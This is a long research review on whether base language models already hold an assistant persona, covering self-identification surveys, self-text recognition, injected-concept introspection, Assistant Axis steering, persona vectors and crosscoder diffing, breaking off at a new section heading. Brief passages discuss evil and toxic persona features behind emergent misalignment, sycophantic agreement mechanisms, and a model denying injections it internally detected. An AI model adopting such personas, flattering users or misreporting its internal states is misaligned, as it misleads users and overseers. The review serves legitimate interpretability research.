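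In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) make the hypothesis more precise by asking how short a program can be and still reach a given score on a task when it has access to a model's parameters. The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the parameters. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance, but getting the most out of a pretrained model could take megabytes or gigabytes. Post-training reduced this by several orders of magnitude, so it makes abilities much easier to reach even when the pretrained model already had them.

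Even a 151-kilobyte program could either select an assistant persona that already existed or build one from a description. Picking one character out of a billion equally likely ones takes only 30 bits, and 151 kilobytes has room for about 25,000 words, enough to describe a character in detail.

The chess result is weak evidence about character, because a model can learn to solve chess puzzles without changing its manners or values. It could also take on a new character without learning a new skill, and some evidence suggests that character is easier to bring out. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports that giving a base model only the superficial part of what an aligned model had learned was enough for safety and for avoiding toxic language. The base model still did worse than the aligned model on mathematics and on questions that test for common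 misconceptions.

This makes it more plausible that post-training mostly selects the assistant's manner from what the base model already has. But safety and politeness are traits of many people in the training data. Marks and colleagues list others that are rare in fiction, such as being comfortable with being switched off, coordinating with many copies of oneself and not minding the lack of a lasting memory. A base model may be able to build these from familiar traits such as calm and modesty, or post-training may have to teach them. Measuring how many more or fewer bits it takes to bring out each of these traits than to bring out politeness would help show how much of a modern assistant's character a base model already contains.

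## What base models say about themselves

A base model's answer to "Who are you?" may not show whether it already contains an assistant, because the model continues the question like any other text. The question appears in job interviews, novels and chatbot transcripts, with different answers in each. The model's reply reflects which speaker it predicts will come next, and that speaker may have nothing to do with the model itself.

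### Mostly people, sometimes a chatbot in a story

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, asked two families of small open models ten questions about their inner life, such as whether they were conscious. Each question came in five versions: a plain question, a story in which somebody asks a chatbot, a quotation whose source the model had to supply, a report of what the model had replied, and the question after a statement that the model has no inner life. Šekrst sampled 25 continuations of each version and repeated the test at dozens of points during pretraining.

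Pythia-410M, which was trained on text from before ChatGPT, wrote as an AI in the first person in 62 of 42,500 continuations, or 0.15%. Šekrst read all 62 and judged them accidental. The model usually wrote as a person, such as an interviewee answering a reporter or someone discussing meditation.

OLMo 2 1B's pretraining data included some chatbot transcripts. The base model began to write as an AI at some point in the first 147 billion tokens, but the rate stayed low for the rest of the four trillion. Of its 765 first-person claims to be an AI, 74% came in the story version. It made such a claim in only 0.8% of its responses to the plain question. Yet 29% of all its continuations mentioned an AI in the third person, so the model had learned a good deal about chatbots and could write as one.

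Maczan's 12% for chatbot disclaimers in base models is much higher, but it comes from mostly larger and newer models and more leading prompts.

Šekrst ran the same questions after each stage of OLMo 2's post-training:

| OLMo 2 1B | Base | SFT | DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes as an AI, with chat template | Not tested | 31.1% | 33.5% | 33.8% |
| Writes as an AI, plain text | 1.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 5.2% |
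| Affirms an inner life, plain question | 30.0% | 25.2% | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| Denies an inner life, plain question | 41.2% | 44.0% | 61.2% | 58.8% |

The last two rows use the chat template for the post-trained versions. Supervised fine-tuning made the model write as an AI, and preference training then halved the affirmations. But most of the new self-description disappeared when Šekrst removed the chat template. The base model's 1.8% is therefore weaker evidence against a persona than it looks, because even the finished chatbot rarely describes itself as an AI in plain text.

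The finished chatbot also writes as if it were human at times. When Šekrst asked it to write a diary entry as itself, it described a person's day in 24 of 25 entries, with walks by a river and jogs through a park. A larger chatbot might make this mistake less often, as all of Šekrst's models had 1.4 billion parameters or fewer.

Base models already distinguish to some extent between themselves and a typical person when they answer questionnaires. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) tested 206 open models, 82 of them base models, with items designed around the way language models answer. Each model answered once as itself and once as a typical person. Base models agreed more with statements about distress, loss of control and similar flaws when answering as the typical person, by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

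This could mean that a base model treats "yourself" as referring to a calm machine. It could also come from imitating people, who tend to describe themselves more favourably than they describe others. The change after post-training is easier to interpret. In 62 of 67 pairs of a base model and its post-trained version, the post-trained version described itself as warmer, more absorbed and more concerned with meaning, by 0.20 on average. This warm self-description is a familiar part of the assistant, and much of it evidently comes from post-training.

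### Claims to be another company's model

Chatbots quite often give the wrong name. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found this in seven of 27 models. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models claimed the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. *Some models don't identify with their official name* tested 102 models and found that 38 named another model at least once. *Who do LLMs self-identify as* later tested 190 models and put the share at about 60%.

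These shares depend heavily on how many questions each model got. A model that gives a wrong name 1% of the time has a 43% chance of giving at least one in the earlier sweep's 56 tries and a 96% chance in the later sweep's 320. The rate per answer is more informative. In the later sweep it was about 8% overall and below 1% for the median model, so a few models account for most of the wrong names.

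These results are all from post-trained models, and the surveys don't compare them with their base models. Li and colleagues concluded that the wrong names were errors, not signs of a relabelled product, because the outputs of the models that gave wrong names differed clearly from those of the models they named. But a model trained on some of ChatGPT's conversations could still produce quite different outputs. The false names could have come from pretraining or post-training, and researchers would have to question the base models too to find out which.

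Chatbots also differ in which wrong names they give. When Kimi K2, a Chinese chatbot, gives a wrong name, the name is Claude at least 95% of the time. Another chatbot, Perceptron Mk1, gives a wrong name in 88% of its answers, but those names cover more than a dozen identities. Kimi appears to have picked up one identity, while Perceptron seems to have none. We can make the same distinction for a base model if we have a way to measure it.

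### Measuring a stable identity

An experimenter can ask a base model who it is 100 times, sort the answers by identity and calculate their entropy:

entropy = − sum over identities i of p(i) × log₂ p(i)

Here p(i) is the share of answers that give identity i. Suppose 50 answers give ChatGPT, 25 give Claude and 25 give a human. The entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. If 98 answers give ChatGPT and two give Claude, the entropy is 0.14 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of identities, about 2.8 in the first case and 1.1 in the second.

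Lowering the temperature also lowers the entropy. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one. If each identity were a single token, this would turn the 50/25/25 split into about 67/17/17 and lower the entropy to 1.25 bits, although the model hasn't changed.

Even a very low entropy proves little. If 98% of the web pages on which somebody asks an AI for its name continue with "ChatGPT", a perfect imitator of those pages would also score 0.14 bits. A more useful quantity is how far the model's shares p differ from the shares q in its training data:

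divergence = sum over identities i of p(i) × log₂ (p(i) / q(i))

If the model's split and the data's split are both 98/2, the divergence is zero and we have no reason to suppose anything beyond imitation. If the data's split is 60/40 instead, the divergence is about 0.6 bits and needs an explanation. The cause might be a persona, or the prompt might resemble some of those web pages more than others. The experimenter therefore has to choose the comparison pages carefully.

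A model with a stable self should also describe itself the same way when the prompt changes. Suppose a base model always says it is ChatGPT in a chat layout and always gives the same person's name in an interview layout. The entropy of its answers is zero within each layout, but 1 bit when we pool equal numbers of answers from both. The pooled entropy minus the average entropy within each layout measures how much the answers depend on the layout, and here the difference is 1 bit. Researchers can use the same subtraction for paraphrases and translations of the prompt.

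Many chatbots would fail such a test. *Who do LLMs self-identify as* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese, while Qwen2.5 models often gave wrong names in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese. We would expect roughly this pattern if a model partly infers its identity from the language of the conversation, since different chatbots are common in different languages.

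A third test is to put a false name into the prompt. The same sweep included questions of the form "Are you X?", with three invented names, such as Meridian-4, among the real ones. The answers to the invented names show how often a model agrees with any suggestion. This control matters even more for a base model than for a chatbot, because in ordinary writing the answer to "Are you Dr Smith?" is usually yes.

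Consistent answers across prompts aren't always a sign of a self, though. Šekrst's base model denied having an inner life 41% of the time after the plain question and 54% of the time after the statement that it had none. The finished chatbot's figures were 59% and 92%. The suggestion affected the base model less, but the base model was probably writing as a different imaginary person each time, and the average over many such people doesn't have to change much. So we need to look at how much the answers vary under each prompt as well as how much they shift between prompts.

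### Self-talk from almost nothing

Some hobbyists have given base models hardly any prompt to see whether an identity appears. In one informal experiment, a forum user repeatedly fed the base version of Llama 3 8B its own output, about twenty times for each starting text. An empty prompt or a single token led to no consistent role. When the starting text was a sentence telling the model that it was a helpful assistant, the model repeated that sentence over and over, then produced declarations such as "I will fire my entire staff." When the starting text was a greeting labelled as coming from a user, the output included the line "The assistant is the name of the assistant."

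These results are exploratory. The user detected roles by searching for set phrases and ran a compressed copy of the model, and interface text leaked into some of the control runs. Because the user kept feeding the model its own output, a role that persisted over many rounds could also have started by chance. Within these limits, the results don't suggest that an assistant persona is already present when the prompt is empty. Even when given the sentence that named the role, the model did little more than repeat it.

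### Recognising its own text

A model could have some knowledge of itself without being able to state it. One way to check is to test whether it treats its own writing differently from a person's. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) showed the model one text at a time and asked if it had written that text. They counted an answer as correct if the model gave "yes" a higher probability after its own text than after a person's.

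| Source of the texts | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| CNN news summaries | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| BBC news summaries | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Wikipedia tasks | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continuations of existing texts | 65.8% | 48.5% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the base model showed no sign of recognizing its own writing. The chat model's ability was modest. When the two texts were the same length, it could still tell its own from a person's but had little or no success telling it from another chatbot's, so it may mainly have learned what chatbots sound like.

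A base model may also fail because it doesn't understand the question. G. and Lindsey found that post-trained models are more certain when reading their own text, and measuring this avoids the problem because it requires no question. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B was about equally certain whoever had written the text. However, the "own" text in that comparison came from its post-trained version, so this result alone doesn't show that the base model would fail to recognise text it had written itself.

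G. and Lindsey also tested OLMo 3 32B after each stage of training, this time on text that each version had written itself. The base model was essentially no more certain of its own text than of other text. After SFT, the model was more certain of its own text, but only when the text appeared in the assistant's turn. DPO extended the effect to the user's turn and to plain text, and reinforcement learning strengthened it. A base model's writing is probably less predictable than a chatbot's replies, which could hide a small effect in the base model. But if the base model already had the effect, it is hard to explain why it appeared first in the assistant's turn and spread from there.

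A base model's predictions become more certain after a run of words to which it gave high probability, and at low temperatures most of the words it generates are of this kind. G. and Lindsey suggest that post-training may amplify this tendency.

G. and Lindsey also tested whether the content of a model's reply is settled before the reply starts. They gave the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B eight open requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and sampled 50 replies to each. The post-trained model returned to the same few subjects, while the base model's subjects varied more on every request. When they started the reply with a subject they had chosen, the post-trained model became less certain of the words that followed and the base model became more certain. The post-trained model's subject seems to have been settled already, and the new opening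 contradicted it. For the base model, the opening narrowed down what the text might be about, as answers do in a game of twenty questions when no object has been chosen.

### Detecting an injected concept

Recognising a text depends on its contents, so a stricter test of self-knowledge changes the model's internal activity and keeps the text the same. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) recorded a model's internal activity when it was asked about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then added the resulting pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. The prompt is the same with and without the injection, so a model that guesses only from the text can't do better than chance.

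Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best settings, and never reported one when nothing had been injected. The injection didn't make it answer yes to unrelated questions, so it hadn't simply become more agreeable. The base models Lindsey tested often reported injected concepts when there were none, and none of the models did better than chance.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) found the same in open models. The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without one. According to the prompt, half of the trials include an injection, so a model continuing a plausible record of the experiment would report one about that often. The base model's reports are an example of fluent self-description with no connection to the state it describes.

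For OLMo 3.1 32B, Macar and colleagues could also see when the ability appeared. They subtracted the rate of false alarms from the rate of detections:

| Version of OLMo 3.1 32B | Detections minus false alarms |
|---|---|
| Released SFT version | −11.5 points |
| Released DPO version | +9.8 points |
| DPO on the base model, without SFT | +8.4 points |
| DPO on the SFT version, preferences shuffled | +0.6 points |
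| DPO on the SFT version, preferences reversed | −21.8 points |

After SFT, the model wrote as an assistant but still couldn't tell whether anything had been injected, so a model can have the assistant voice without this ability. Training the model to prefer better replies to worse ones produced the ability, and the subject of the replies made little difference. Five thousand pairs of replies were enough when this training began from the SFT version.

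Such a small amount of training might suggest that the base model already carried the signal and only needed to connect it to an answer, but Macar and colleagues traced detection in Gemma to a circuit that is missing from the base model. In the post-trained version, some features promote "no" as the default answer, and other features switch them off when they register a disturbance. Models can carry hidden signals of this kind, though, so their denials can understate what they could report. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that almost always denied an injection, although its internal activity showed clear traces of detection. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model's sensitivity rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6 percentage points more false alarms.

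The ability to detect injections is not entirely confined to the assistant. Post-trained Gemma still detected them, though less often, when Macar and colleagues reversed or removed the speakers' roles. It began to report injections that hadn't happened when they presented the exchange as a story or as a conversation between two named characters.

### Guessing that the author is an AI

Some people who have worked with base models would not call them ignorant of what they are. One early user of GPT-4's base model reported that long texts written with it tended to start describing themselves and the software used to write them, though the prompt mentioned neither. Some continuations included warnings to the user about playing with a technology that understands itself. Others included complaints that the text had become gibberish, and then ended.

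The user's method makes such passages more likely. At each step the model produced four continuations, and the user, who admitted to liking this kind of text, kept the most interesting one. Suppose each continuation has a 5% chance of hinting that a machine is writing. After twenty steps, or 80 continuations, there is a 98% chance that at least one hint has appeared. If the user keeps it, later continuations will build on it. Some of the writing was also about language models to begin with, which made such passages more likely.

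Selection may not explain everything, because a base model could plausibly infer that the text it is continuing was written by an AI. One base model identified a journalist from a short passage of his writing. Machine-written text has peculiarities too, such as repetition and sudden loss of coherence. A capable model could notice them and conclude that the author is an AI, which would be correct if the model had written the text itself.

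A base model could infer from a passage that an AI wrote it, but that would still be a conclusion about the document's author, which a human editor or a different model could reach from the same page. To test whether the model recognizes its own writing, an experimenter could give it passages written by itself, by another base model of similar quality, and by a person imitating a base model, and count how often it goes on to write as an AI. If the passages look alike, a model that only guesses at authors should do so about equally often for all three. A model that recognizes its own writing should respond differently to the passages it wrote. The experimenter would have to keep every continuation, not just the striking ones.

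Smaller base models failed, but a much larger one might not. Among the post-trained models that G. and Lindsey tested, the advantage for a model's own text was absent at about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion, so base models of GPT-4's size should be tested too. Even if one passed, that wouldn't make it an assistant. The machine in those reported texts threatens, complains and breaks off the conversation, more like a science fiction character than a chatbot that offers further help.

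## What the activations of base models show

A base model could represent an assistant even if its text never identifies it as one, so researchers have also looked at its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. They found that base models associate assistant-like text with helpful people and distinguish it from other text. But the main experiments on the assistant used text written by chatbots or directions taken from chatbots' activations, so they are weaker evidence about base models than they might seem.

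### Directions and steering

At every token, each layer of a language model produces a list of several thousand numbers. We can treat this list as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, and look for a direction in that space that corresponds to a trait. The usual method is to collect some text that has the trait and some that lacks it, and subtract one average from the other:

direction = mean activity on text with the trait − mean activity on text without it

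In a toy model with two activations, the averages might be (5, 2) for polite text and (1, 2) for rude text. Subtracting the second from the first gives (4, 0) as the direction for politeness. But this direction includes every systematic difference between the two collections. If chatbots wrote all the polite text and people wrote all the rude text, the direction would mix politeness with whatever else is typical of chatbots.

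To compare two directions v and w, researchers usually calculate their cosine:

cosine = (v · w) / (length of v × length of w)

A cosine of 1 means that v and w point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine between −0.05 and 0.05. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore far larger than chance would produce, although the directions are still 73 degrees apart.

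A network might register a trait without using that information, so researchers also steer the model by adding the direction to its activity while it writes:

new activity = old activity + strength × typical length of the activity × (direction / length of the direction)

If steering a model along a direction makes it write more politely, the direction affects its behaviour. Steering can't show whether the direction was active beforehand, because the experimenter activated it.

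### The Assistant Axis in chatbots

Lu and colleagues mapped the characters that three post-trained models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) can play. They used five system prompts for each of 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and had each model answer 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. An AI judge checked how fully the model played the role in each reply. They then averaged the model's activations over the replies to get a vector for the role. Many roles got two vectors, one for replies fully in character and one for replies in which the model still called itself an AI.

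They analysed these vectors with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the one at right angles to it along which they differ most, and so on. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 components accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. The first component was much the same in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and leviathans at the other. When the models answered without a role, their average activity was close to the consultants' end of this component but far from both ends of the other components.

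Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis more directly:

Assistant Axis = mean activity of the default assistant − mean of the vectors for fully played roles

In the middle layer, where the researchers ran most of their tests, the axis had a cosine above 0.71 with the first component in every model. Steering chatbots along the axis changed their behaviour. When the researchers steered Qwen away from the assistant end and asked it, in the role of an economist, where it came from, it said it was born in São Paulo. When they steered the models towards the assistant end, prompts that assign a harmful character produced fewer harmful replies.

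The researchers' choice of replies may partly explain why the first component measures how assistant-like a role is. All the replies came from a model that plays an assistant unless told otherwise, and the vectors included replies in which it never fully dropped that character. A large difference between staying an assistant and becoming somebody else was therefore likely but not guaranteed, since in Llama 3.1 70B the first component did not clearly separate assistant-like roles from the rest.

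### A base model reading a chatbot's replies

Lu and colleagues tested whether this structure predates post-training by running replies written by the post-trained Gemma 2 27B through its base version and repeating the analysis on the base model's activations. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the post-trained model, and the default assistant's replies again fell at one end of the first component.

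They also compared the vectors for individual roles and found a cosine above 0.99 between the two models for every role. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each role's vector includes whatever activity is common to all the replies. If two vectors share a part of length 10 and each has a distinctive part of length 1, with all three parts at right angles to one another, their cosine is 100/101, or 0.99, even though the distinctive parts are unrelated. The match between components is better evidence because the researchers subtracted the average over all roles before calculating the components.

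Even so, the simulation account predicts that match. A consultant's reply and a ghost's reply continue differently, so a base model has to distinguish them to predict either one well. The replies also contained many clues, including statements that the speaker was an AI. And the two models have a lot in common, since post-training starts from the base model's parameters. We would need to know how closely their components match on an unrelated collection, such as 275 kinds of recipe. If they matched just as closely there, the original match would mainly show that post-training changes little about how the network processes text.

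The experiment supports the claim that base Gemma already distinguishes a chatbot's default replies from its role-play, along much the same directions as the chatbot does. It doesn't establish whether base Gemma would produce anything like those default replies on its own. Anthropic's summary of the research can give a stronger impression, because it describes the axes from the base and post-trained models as very similar without mentioning that a post-trained model wrote the text.

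### Steering base models towards the assistant

In another experiment, Lu and colleagues took the Assistant Axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions. The base models completed openings such as "My job is to", "I exist to" and "I would describe myself as". The researchers collected 400 completions for each opening and steering strength, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted them into categories.

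Pushing towards the assistant end produced more speakers in supportive and professional jobs, such as therapists and consultants, and markedly fewer with a religious or spiritual purpose. Speakers also described themselves as friendly, kind or helpful more often. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and less curious.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters in the base model and gains other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training. The evidence for the human characters is good, because the base model came up with the therapists itself, but the evidence that the AI association comes later is weaker. The categories for the speaker's purpose included mental health, religion and the professions but not AI, so an AI speaker would have fallen under a heading such as "other". The researchers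 chose the categories after summarising the completions, so they would probably have added one for AI if AI speakers had increased greatly, but they could have missed a small increase. Openings like "My job is to" also make a human speaker more likely.

The details depend on the steering direction. Steering base Gemma with the first principal component instead of the Assistant Axis produced more professional jobs and fewer in mental health. This difference isn't surprising, since a cosine of 0.71 puts the two directions about 45 degrees apart, but we shouldn't put much weight on the therapists in particular. The decline in religious purposes appeared with both directions.

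These results partly support the shared-representation claim, because a direction derived from a chatbot's replies also made speakers in ordinary first-person text more helpful. They don't support the default claim, because helpful speakers became more common only when the researchers steered the model towards them. Steering the other way could presumably make ghosts or bards more common.

### "Evil" forms early too

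Directions for individual traits appear very early in pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, by Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, followed four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B's pretraining. Unlike Lu and colleagues, they extracted the directions from text that the base model had written. Because a base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, they described a character called Alex, who was either malicious or kind, and had the model continue a sentence such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". An AI judge discarded continuations that were incoherent or didn't fit the description.

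The method first worked after about 0.22% of pretraining. The traits may have formed earlier, since the method needs a model that can write coherently. The steering effect of the evil direction levelled off by about 12 billion tokens, while the humorous direction still barely worked at the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest this is because evil is simple and common online, whereas humour takes skills that the model was still learning.

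Directions from early checkpoints can steer the finished chatbot, but the earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, and directions from later checkpoints generally had a larger effect. The result was less clear for Apertus-8B, which was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens. Directions for evil from before the 13-trillion-token mark had almost no effect on its chat version, but most directions for impoliteness and sycophancy from the same period could still steer it.

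Moskvoretskii and colleagues argue that a chatbot's assistant persona is a particular combination of traits learned in pretraining. This is plausible, but they did not extract a direction for the assistant itself. A base model could equally use separate directions for kindness, calm and expertise to write a doctor or a good neighbour.

Evil is one of these traits, which is the main reason not to treat early formation as evidence of a latent assistant. If a direction that forms early and still works in the chatbot showed that a persona was already present, OLMo-3 would have had an evil persona before it had been trained on 1% of its data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports internal features for misaligned personas, including a toxic one, that help explain why narrow training can make a model broadly malicious. According to *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers have found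 such features in base models too. A base model evidently represents many characters, good and bad, that later training can strengthen.

A character's direction also depends on the format of the text it is extracted from. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted the evil direction separately from descriptions of Alex, from dialogues and from stories. The cosine between any two of these directions was below 0.5, yet each made the model's text more evil in most of the other formats. If the same is true of an assistant character, its direction in chat transcripts could differ a good deal from its direction in stories and still have similar effects.

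### Looking for features that only the chatbot has

Researchers can also approach the problem from the other side and look for anything in a chatbot that its base model lacks. They often use sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions, called features, and describe the network's activity at each token as a combination of a few of them. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a version that learns one dictionary for two models at once:

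activity in model m ≈ sum over features j of (strength of j at this token) × (direction of j in model m)

Each feature has a single strength shared by the base model and the chatbot, but a separate direction in each. If its direction in the base model has length zero, the feature seems to exist only in the chatbot. Such comparisons have found few chatbot-only features, which fits the view that post-training mostly reuses what the model learned in pretraining.

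Some of the features that do appear to be new are artefacts. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), which compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, traces the problem to a penalty that discourages long directions. A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose the method chooses the recorded length that minimises

(true length − recorded length)² + recorded length

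The best recorded length is the true length minus 0.5, or zero if that would be negative. A feature with a true length of 2 in the chatbot and 0.4 in the base model then gets recorded lengths of 1.5 and 0, so it looks new even though the base model had a weak version of it. *Using Crosscoders for Diffing Base and Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2024), a project from the research training programme MATS, had earlier reported easily interpretable features specific to the chat version of the same model. Some of those may also have had weak counterparts in the base model.

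Other problems with the method could hide features that really are new. A standard crosscoder tends to describe both models with shared features. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) therefore reserves part of the dictionary for each model, which revealed that Qwen has a feature for agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives that Llama lacks. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tend to be hard to interpret because they respond to many unrelated things. A researcher who counts only the clear ones will probably underestimate how many features are new.

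Even a reliable finding that post-training adds no new features would not settle whether the base model already has an assistant persona. Post-training could build an assistant entirely out of features that the base model used for other speakers, just as a novelist can invent a character without inventing any words. Post-training can also connect old features in new ways. For example, Macar and colleagues traced Gemma's ability to detect injected concepts to a circuit that its base model lacks.

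Work on particular behaviours suggests that post-training often strengthens or rearranges what is already in the base model. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that carry an opinion from the prompt into the answer. The base model already had them, and post-training amplified them while leaving the parts that retrieve the correct answer almost unchanged. The researchers had to reword their prompts for the base model, which had not learned the chat convention that "I", as in "I believe the answer is", refers to the user and "you" refers to the model. This model therefore tended to agree with a stated answer before it had learned fixed roles for the user and the assistant.

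*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports a similar rearrangement for emotions. The base version of Llama 8B already detected emotional content, but its activations hardly grouped texts by emotion. Texts expressing the same emotion were only 0.001 more alike than other texts on a cosine measure, and post-training raised this gap to 0.107. In Gemma 9B, however, the base model grouped emotions more clearly than the chat version did. This is a reason for caution about the close match Lu and colleagues found between base and post-trained components, since they ran that comparison only on a Gemma model and other base models might be less well organised.

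### The assistant direction in 31 languages

Even in a chatbot, the assistant may not correspond to a single direction. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) repeated Lu and colleagues' method in 31 languages with the post-trained model Qwen3-32B, using translations of 30 roles and 50 questions. The cosine between the English axis and the axes for the other languages ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743.

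| Languages, by share of web pages | Mean cosine with the English axis |
|---|---|
| High (above 1%) | 0.846 |
| Medium (0.1–1%) | 0.777 |
| Low (below 0.1%) | 0.577 |

Sampling noise explains little of this. Two separate extractions of the axis had a cosine of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili. If the true English and Swahili directions were identical, we would expect noise of that size to lower their cosine to about √(0.969 × 0.886), or 0.93, far above 0.378. Chinese also breaks the pattern in the table. It is common on the web and Qwen's developer is Chinese, yet its axis has a cosine of only 0.621 with the English one.

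The assistant character is at least partly shared across languages. The J-lens, a technique for reading directions as words, linked most of the axes to similar terms, such as "recommendations". The axes also had similar effects. When Yoo and colleagues steered the model away from the assistant in nine languages, it gave harmful help only 2.1 percentage points more often with a language's own axis than with the English one.

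For the shared-representation claim, this means that a post-trained model's assistant is partly shared between languages and partly specific to each. We can hardly expect a base model to have a more unified assistant than a model trained to be one. But we don't know whether the assistant varies more between languages than other concepts do. A direction for nurses might vary just as much, because the model has read less about nurses in Swahili than in English. Translation errors could also contribute, since GPT-5.6 Sol translated the prompts and nobody checked the translations. And because the study covers only a post-trained model, we can't tell how much of the variation comes from what Qwen learned from the web and how much from the amount of post-training each language received.

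### Role-play and stories

A chatbot's role-play is also a questionable substitute for the characters in a base model's text. *Many Are My Names*, by Danilov and colleagues, compared three kinds of text from the post-trained model Gemma-3-4B-IT: its default replies, its replies as a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog, and its stories. The researchers used sparse autoencoders at three depths to look for features that, when amplified, made other speakers behave like the assistant.

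These features stay active in role-play but mostly disappear in stories. One, which makes the model validate the user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5% of replies, whether the speaker was the assistant, the robot or the dog. Danilov and colleagues conclude that the model builds role-play characters, but not story characters, on top of the assistant. They confirmed their main claims on Llama-3.1-8B.

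The evidence comes from only eight features at the early layer, five at the middle layer and two at the late layer. Role-play and stories also differ in more than their characters, because in role-play the model has to reply to someone who has just spoken to it, often in distress, while in a story it has no one to answer or comfort. Some of the features might therefore represent answering a person rather than the assistant itself.

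If Danilov and colleagues are right, their finding creates a problem for the Assistant Axis, which Lu and colleagues calculated by subtracting role-play from default replies. In simplified form:

default reply = assistant core + plain manner

role-play reply = assistant core + theatrical manner

default − role-play = plain manner − theatrical manner

The core cancels out, and the axis mostly measures how plainly the speaker talks. Some of Lu and colleagues' results fit this. Pushing Gemma and Llama far from the assistant end produced mystical, poetic prose, and pushing base models towards it reduced talk of spiritual purposes. But the axis can't measure only manner, since it also affects whether a chatbot helps with harmful requests. Still, an axis that contrasts the assistant with characters in stories might capture more of what distinguishes the assistant.

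That contrast would suit a base model better in any case. A base model has no default assistant for its characters to build on, unless the latent-persona view is correct, and most of the characters it has learned about come from stories, forums and other ordinary text. The features in *Many Are My Names* all come from post-trained models, so we don't know whether a base model's chatbot characters would share a core with its other characters, such as janitors and dogs.

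### An axis from a base model's own text

None of these studies extracted an assistant direction from text that a base model had written itself. Moskvoretskii and colleagues have shown that this is feasible for traits, and their method could be adapted to characters. An experimenter could write plain-text prompts of equal length that introduce an AI assistant, a nurse, a pirate and a few dozen others, and have the base model continue each of them in both dialogues and stories. Every character should face the same questions, so that the directions don't simply reflect different topics. For each character c,

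direction of c = mean activity on c's text − mean activity on all the characters' text

This treats all the characters alike, whereas the Assistant Axis is defined with the assistant at one end. The experimenter should also repeat the calculation without sentences such as "As an AI, I can't", because a direction that depends on them may mostly represent a stock phrase.

The work would take many samples. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted the evil direction from the final base model, 72% of the text from descriptions passed their filter, but only 28% from stories and 14% from dialogues. At 14%, getting a thousand usable dialogues would take about seven thousand attempts. A strict filter would also keep only the most stereotyped assistants, so the experimenter should check whether the results hold with a looser one.

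The resulting directions could then be used to test the default claim. Take letters by real people that the model has not seen in training, cut them in half, and have the base model finish them. Then measure how far the model's activity lies along the assistant direction, both when it writes its own endings and when it reads the real ones:

excess = mean position for the model's endings − mean position for the real endings

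The real endings provide a baseline, which is hard to get from counts of training documents. A base model's writing differs from people's, so some excess might appear for any character. The excesses can be compared after adjusting for how much each direction normally varies. If the excess for the assistant is about the same as for the nurse and other helpful characters, the model is probably just a little too bland or too polite. A clearly larger excess for the assistant would be the first evidence from activations that a base model tends towards the assistant when nothing in the text calls for one.

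Running the experiment on LLaMA 1 as well would be useful, because its web data predates ChatGPT. If LLaMA 1's assistant direction were close to its directions for librarians and consultants, but a newer base model's were far from both, the newer model would probably have learned a distinct AI character from chatbot text. Lu and colleagues' steering results can't show whether this happened, because both of their base models came out after ChatGPT and the axis came from chatbots.

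## Whether the assistant's preferences and judgments appear outside its own turn

A default assistant could also appear when a model writes someone else's words, such as the user's half of a conversation. Nguyen argues that if the assistant is only a character the model plays on the assistant's turn, the model should still predict users much as its base model does. Researchers have tested this by having models finish a user's sentence and by examining their activations partway through a user's message.

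### A coin flip in the user's message

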